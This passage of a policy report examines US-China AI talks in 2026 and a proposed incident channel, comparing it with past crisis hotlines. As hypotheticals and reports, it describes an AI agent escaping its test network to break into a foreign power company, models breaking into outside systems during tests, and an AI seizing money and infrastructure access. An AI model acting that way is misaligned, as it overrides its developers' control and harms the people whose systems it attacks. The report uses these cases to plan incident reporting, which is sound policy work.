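The meeting did little to resolve disputes over AI. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disagreements over chips and export controls remained.

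### The session due in November

It is not clear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place. As of November 17 it had not, and nobody had said who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December no date, delegation or result was publicly known. In Reuters' report of his November 20 interview, Bessent listed the military understanding among the trip's achievements but did not mention a dialogue session.

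The two governments may regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Their September wording would allow this, since it required only an exchange of views. Officials may also have met privately, or the session may have been delayed. If the presidents' conversation was the only exchange, no specialists are known to have compared testing methods, although Bessent had said nine days earlier that he expected them to.

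### Who can test and who can decide

Asia Society attributes presidents' repeated endorsement of talks that produce so little to an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test a frontier model are usually not the people who can commit the government. An endorsement by the two leaders therefore creates "a channel, not a process".

According to this analysis, a government needs five abilities for serious talks on frontier AI: to test models, judge threats to national security, weigh the effects on industry, conduct diplomacy and get a decision from its top leaders. Neither the US nor China has all five in one place.

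| Country | Body | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI | Tests models under voluntary arrangements with five leading companies | Power to stop a release |
| United States | Energy Department and its nuclear security agency | Secret tests of whether models could help someone make nuclear or radiological weapons | Responsibility for other AI risks |
| United States | National Security Agency | Hacking expertise and political weight | An easy way to sit down with China, since it is an intelligence agency |
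| United States | Treasury | Bessent's access to the president and leadership of the talks | Technical staff and a traditional role in AI |
| China | Shanghai AI Lab | Tests for extreme risks | Authority over other developers |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | Contacts among the main safety institutes | Testers of its own and official status |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Security assessments and registration of public AI services | Control of military and industrial policy |
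| China | Foreign ministry | A voice for China in international AI talks | Technical knowledge and power over other ministries |
| China | Commerce ministry | Trade and export tools | Power over the security and planning agencies |

CAISI shows how weak the expert side can be. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the new executive order. The pause was short or partial, since CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain in July. A Chinese counterpart could still reasonably wonder whether an arrangement with CAISI would last.

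On the Chinese side, authority is divided near the top. He Lifeng is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo, which makes him senior to most officials a foreign negotiator could meet. But the internet regulator answers to a commission in which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a leading role, and another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science policy. The armed forces have a separate chain of command. He Lifeng could therefore accept an American proposal and then have to persuade several equals or superiors.

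Suppose the two delegations wanted to promise that every powerful model would pass a test for biological misuse before release. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Lab could probably design the test together, and Bessent and He Lifeng could accept it for their governments. American companies would still be free to ignore it, because all their testing arrangements are voluntary. China would need the Cyberspace Administration to enforce it, and a company that only published a model's weights might fall outside that agency's present rules.

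Experts on the two sides also have little official contact. Asia Society finds that American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community even when both attended the same international meetings. Some contacts would be awkward, partly because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the stronger Chinese institutes, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025. When Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, people in Washington can easily suspect them of wanting the technology.

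The study suggests starting with weapons misuse, since neither government wants weapons knowledge to reach third parties. Its advice on hacking is inconsistent. The summary lists cybersecurity among the first subjects to discuss, but a later passage calls it particularly sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. The later passage seems more accurate, and the British and American tests of Kimi K3 show how quickly any discussion of hacking becomes an assessment of the other country's products.

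Bureaucracy explains the lack of any technical result well, but it does not explain the two-year gap, because in 2026 the presidents revived the talks within weeks without having built a new institution. The gap also did not prevent the Lima statement, which needed no testers. Asia Society accepts that mistrust and rivalry remain fundamental. The two governments can evidently produce something simple when both leaders want it. The shortage of expert officials with authority starts to matter when the leaders want something complicated.

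### Useful start or ceremony

After the Washington summit, analysts cited by CBS News saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Geopolitechs had made a similar case for the Geneva talks, saying that a calm conversation had some value given how bad relations were.

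Others expect little cooperation. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI as a way to compete globally, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Most of the analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, though some said modest steps could lead to more.

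Written commitments, named officials and follow-up give a fairer test than the leaders' tone, which was warm on nearly every occasion.

| Meeting | Who took part | What they put in writing on AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Biden and Xi | Agreement to hold talks | Geneva, six months later |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Chhabra and Center; Yang | Separate summaries | A second round agreed but not held |
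| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | No known procedures |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | A Chinese announcement of talks | New York, four months later |
| New York, September 2026 | Bessent and He | No joint document | The Washington agreement, within a week |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A dialogue and an incident channel | No confirmed session or named staff by early December |
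| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Xi's call for coordination, in China's account | A further meeting planned for mid-December |

The sceptics are mostly right about written commitments. In three years the two governments put one rule of conduct in writing, on nuclear weapons, and agreed on two channels for talks. None of this restricts how a company in either country develops, tests or releases a model. Both countries were already willing to follow the nuclear rule, which they agreed on in Lima, but it has some value as a public standard.

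Between 2024 and 2026, the officials in the talks became more senior but less specialised. Bessent and He can reach their presidents directly, which Chhabra and Yang could not do as easily. But nobody below Bessent and He is publicly known to be responsible for AI in the dialogue. They also handle tariffs, soybeans and rare earths, so they can't spend much time on questions such as how to test an AI model.

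The best argument for calling the talks a start is that the later ones led to further steps. Nothing followed the Geneva talks, but the Beijing talks led to talks in New York, which led to an agreed text, all within about four months and despite a public quarrel over distillation. That record looks weaker if the November session did not happen.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the future of the tariff truce. They could name the people who will run the AI dialogue, including at least one from CAISI and one from a Chinese laboratory that tests models, without either losing ground in the AI race. If they leave Miami without doing even this, it will be hard to keep describing the dialogue as more than a summit agenda item.

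## A direct line for AI incidents

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would let either government quickly alert the other to a dangerous AI event. The United States and China have had crisis lines since 1998, but China has often left them unanswered. A new line will be little use unless the people at each end are allowed to use it.

### From detection to reply

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, which escapes from its test network one night and starts breaking into the computers of a Chinese power company. Nobody in Washington ordered this, but officials in Beijing have no way of knowing that. For a channel to help, five things have to happen:

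1. Someone detects the event. The power company may see only an ordinary break-in, and the developer may not know that its agent has escaped. If it does know, it may be slow to tell its own government.
2. An official judges the event serious enough to report. Waiting for certainty wastes hours, but a government that reports every suspicious login will soon find that nobody reads its messages.
3. The official reaches a named counterpart. That person may be asleep, lack the authority to take the call, or not understand what an AI agent is.
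4. The counterpart checks the message. A deliberate attacker would also call the attack an accident, and the records that could settle the matter belong to a private company.
5. The receiving government answers. It might ask the Americans to shut the agent down and tell its own forces not to retaliate, but officials may need their leaders' approval to say anything.

If each step independently works 80% of the time, the whole sequence works about 33% of the time. A phone line that never failed would make the third step certain, but would raise that figure only to 41%. Most of the improvement has to come from better reporting inside each country and from officials who are free to reply.

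### Hotlines since 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages home through a commercial telegraph company, whose messenger collected them by hand. The two governments set up a direct link the following year. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, notes that their leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The link carried text instead of speech, which gave each side time to read a message carefully before replying. In 1971 the two countries agreed to use it to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons.

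The United States and China opened a telephone line between their presidents in 1998 and a defence telephone link between their armed forces in 2008. They added video to the defence link in 2015 and opened a hotline on cybercrime in 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces how communication worked in actual crises, whether or not the Americans used one of these lines.

| Crisis | American attempt | Result |
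|---|---|---|
| 1999, US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton phoned President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days |
| 2001, collision of an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter | The US ambassador phoned the foreign ministry | The ministry answered after 12 hours |
| 2016, Chinese seizure of an American underwater drone | The Americans radioed the Chinese ship | The crew acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
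| 2020, Chinese fear of an American attack | General Mark Milley used the defence link | He got through and reassured his counterpart |
| 2022, Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach their counterparts | Neither got through |
| 2023, American shooting down of a Chinese balloon | Austin used the defence link | China refused the call |

The record may look worse than it is. Ruhl points out that most crisis communications are secret, and a refused call probably makes the news more often than a useful one. Still, China failed to respond promptly in five of these six cases.

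The 2020 call differed from the 2023 call in a way that matters for AI: the Chinese military believed an American attack might be coming and wanted to know whether it was. Milley told his counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack. Unofficial contacts had already told the Pentagon about China's fears, which is partly why the hotline worked.

When US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart in February 2023, the United States had already shot down the Chinese balloon, and he could only offer an explanation. China's defence ministry declined the call, saying Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. China seems more likely to answer when it needs information than when the United States wants to explain itself. It might well answer a call about an escaped AI agent in its power grid if its officials were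 already worried about the agent.

### Why Beijing leaves the phone ringing

Freeman and McFarland report that Chinese leaders see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders". American ships and aircraft regularly operate near China's coast, and Beijing wants them to leave. If a hotline makes a collision less likely to lead to war, the United States can operate there with less worry. If a hotline halved the chance that any one patrol ends in a clash, and the United States responded by sending twice as many patrols, the total danger would stay the same and China would have twice as many American patrols off its coast. Washington offers the hotline as a safety measure, but Beijing sees it as cover for aggression, which is a version of the security dilemma.

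There are other explanations for China's silence in a crisis. Chinese strategists have written about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a quick reassurance would give up that chance. Lower-ranking officials also can't speak to foreigners until the leadership has settled on a position, which can take days, and those who speak sooner risk being accused of foreign influence. A better procedure might help officials who want to reply but can't, though it won't persuade a leader who thinks silence is useful.

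Ruhl replies that China's habit of ignoring hotlines is a reason to put more effort into them, since Washington and Moscow also had to develop a culture of using theirs. This argument is only partly convincing, because it took the Cuban missile crisis to create that culture. Freeman and McFarland would keep negotiating over crisis lines because the negotiations help to repair relations after a crisis, but they warn Washington against relying on the lines during one.

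The seatbelt argument applies to some AI incidents much more than to others. Ruhl gives the example of an American military drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Beijing doesn't want the swarm there, so it would object to a hotline for drone accidents for the same reason it objects to existing hotlines. In his other example, an AI system built in a third country begins accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Neither the United States nor China would be creating the danger in that case, and both would want to know about it.

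An AI channel is therefore most likely to work for civilian accidents and criminal misuse. It is less likely to work in a military confrontation, where a misunderstanding could do the most harm.

### A Chinese cargo ship and an American chatbot

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN revealed the episode on September 18 in a report by Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

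The mistake came from a chatbot. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. It combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the report look like ordinary, checked work.

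CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, which commands American forces in the region, had no immediate comment. One source said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China could have responded to a boarding with protests or sanctions.

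US officials could not have used a channel to Beijing to detect this error. Nobody in the US government knew there was an AI incident to announce until officials re-examined the report, and after they did, there was no longer an operation to explain.

The Americans could have asked China about the cargo before sending anyone to board. But asking would have warned the crew if the report was true, and a Chinese denial might not have convinced anyone if it was false. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, the Americans insisted on an inspection, and the inspectors found nothing. The two governments were in contact throughout, but this made little difference because the Americans trusted their own intelligence more than China's denial.

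A channel would have been most useful if the boarding had gone ahead. Washington could have told Beijing within minutes that it had acted on a mistake and was withdrawing. The Belgrade bombing is a discouraging precedent, since the United States also blamed that on faulty intelligence and Jiang would not come to the phone. Even so, an early written message might have given Chinese leaders an explanation to consider before they chose a response.

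The United States could also have told China about the near miss afterwards. Chinese officials may instead have learned of it from CNN, two days before Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York to discuss AI. But telling them privately would have meant admitting that American intelligence was using intercepts to investigate Chinese shipping, so Washington might understandably have preferred to say nothing.

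The best protection against a repeat is better checks inside the US military. The military could require analysts to label intelligence written with AI and have another person check the original evidence before anyone acts on it. CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies follow different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, a gap Washington can fix without contacting China.

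### Proposals for a better line

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* finds the existing lines weak in speed, expertise, agreed procedures and resilience. Karson and Koh, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published this provisional proposal after the Beijing summit of May 2026.

Speed is the most obvious problem. A call on the defence link needs 48 hours' notice, but an AI agent could break into a network in a few hours. Freeman and McFarland favour Ruhl's idea of a text line that lets the recipient confirm that a message has arrived without sending a formal reply. A duty officer in Beijing could do this without speaking for the government, and officials in Washington would at least know that someone had read their message. This seems the best answer to the problem of China's hierarchy, and it would cost very little.

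Technical staff would help judge and check messages. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with support from CAISI, which already knows the leading developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration in the same way. The State Department already runs a centre for exchanging nuclear notifications, with a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy. An AI version could have a deputy from CAISI.

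The two governments would also need to agree on a message format, so officials don't have to argue about wording in an emergency. For the escaped agent, the first message might give the time of the escape, the addresses it was attacking from, what the developer had done to stop it, and how sure the Americans were of each fact. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggests that a caller should be able to describe an unusual AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). "Still under investigation" may be the most useful of these labels, because it lets a government call before it knows what happened.

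The proposals disagree most about whether the line would survive a dispute. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline, because automated cyber defences could strike back at each other before anyone understood what had started the exchange. Karson and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies, because China tends to suspend military contacts first. They would also exclude clearly hostile acts by a state from its scope, and keep it in use between emergencies through regular communication.

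A civilian office might not have known about the chatbot in the cargo ship case, but a military line could stop working in a crisis over Taiwan, when the two armed forces would need it most. A civilian line could fail too, since China also suspended talks on climate and drugs in August 2022. The two governments could have both lines and use the same message format on each, so that a message refused on one could be sent on the other.

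Ruhl would also have each country announce major AI training runs and new military uses of AI in advance, as the 1971 agreement required for some missile launches. This is much more ambitious. A rival's satellites can see a missile launch anyway, but a training run is a commercial secret, and neither government is likely to reveal it through a line meant for emergencies.

### What the September agreement leaves open

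Two and a half months after the summit, neither government had publicly named an office to answer messages on the channel. The Treasury leads the American side of the AI talks, but it has no obvious reason to keep AI specialists on duty around the clock. AsiaOne notes that China's foreign ministry has made AI a formal responsibility of its arms control department, whereas no single American department has that job. A Chinese official with an urgent message might therefore not know whom to call.

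The governments also haven't said what counts as an incident. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet contains no definition. The alerts Washington proposed in New York were for threats to national security, while Karson and Koh's definition covers malfunctions, misuse and unexpected behaviour that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response.

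These definitions would lead to different answers in real cases. When American models broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026, the harm seems to have been too small to meet Karson and Koh's definition, though a government might still have seen a threat to national security. Boarding the cargo ship would surely have threatened national security, but Karson and Koh might have excluded it as a deliberate act by a state, even though a chatbot's mistake prompted it. Officials need to settle such cases in advance, because each government will be tempted to read a vague definition in a way that lets it stay silent.

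The most sensitive question is who decides to send a message. If criminals stole the weights of a powerful American model, China could help find them. But telling Beijing would alert Chinese intelligence that copies were in circulation. A developer might oppose the message, CAISI might want to send it, and the White House might take a day to choose between them. The governments could avoid some of this delay by agreeing on a short list of events that officials must report within, say, an hour, without asking their leaders.

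Washington may resist any such duty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the summit that dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. Lonergan notes that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification, so neither country would face a penalty for keeping quiet.

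The two governments could still test whether the line works before they need it. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour. Washington and Beijing could begin with a monthly exercise in which one side reports an invented incident at an inconvenient time and measures how long the other takes to acknowledge it, find a technical expert and reply. If China let the exercises continue during a dispute over Taiwan, that would be better evidence of its intentions than another summit statement.
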